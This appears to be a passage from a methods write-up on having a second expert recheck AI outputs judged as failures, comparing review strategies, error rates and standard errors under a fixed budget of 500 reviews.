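A second expert can check every unflagged output that the first calls a failure. If the first expert has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, this adds half a review per sample on average, because most samples contain no such output. If the second expert repeats a tenth of the first expert's false alarms, false alarms add 10 failures to the estimate instead of 99.

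The second expert will sometimes overturn a correct verdict. If each expert independently misses 30% of failures, requiring both to agree that an output is a failure raises the combined miss rate to 51%. In the unflagged group, this means missing only about four more failures on average, so the second check is worthwhile. In the flagged group, it means missing about 17 more, so a second check helps only if the first expert wrongly rejects more than about 2% of the acceptable outputs. These figures probably overstate the harm, because a failure that one expert noticed is likely to be easier than average for another to notice.

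Rechecking only the reported failures can't find any that the first expert missed. Most of the missed failures come from the flagged group, so evaluators worried about misses could have two experts read every flagged output and count a failure if either reports it. The table compares the options when first and second reviews share the budget of 500. The standard errors don't account for reviewer mistakes.

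| Outputs reviewed twice | Second reviews, on average | Different outputs reviewed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 500 | 0.075 points |
| Unflagged outputs called failures | 0.5 | about 500 | 0.075 points |
| All outputs called failures | 7 | 493 | 0.076 points |
| All flagged outputs | 54 | 446 | 0.080 points |
| All outputs | 250 | 250 | 0.106 points |

Reviewing everything twice doubles the work, and the benefit is uncertain. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second reader reduced the prevalence effect and another in which it did not. Chen and Howe explain that when one person misses a target, the other often misses it too.

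The second expert should not know the first expert's verdict. An expert who receives only suspected failures will expect to find failures, so evaluators could mix each suspected failure with nine outputs that the first expert accepted. That would take ten reviews per suspected failure, and about 60% of samples would contain no suspected unflagged failures.

Before the review starts, the evaluators should also decide how many experts will check each suspected failure and how to settle disagreements. Otherwise, a developer could keep asking for new opinions on a heavily weighted failure until someone overturns it. If each expert has a 30% chance of missing a real failure, the chance that at least one of three will miss it is about 66%.
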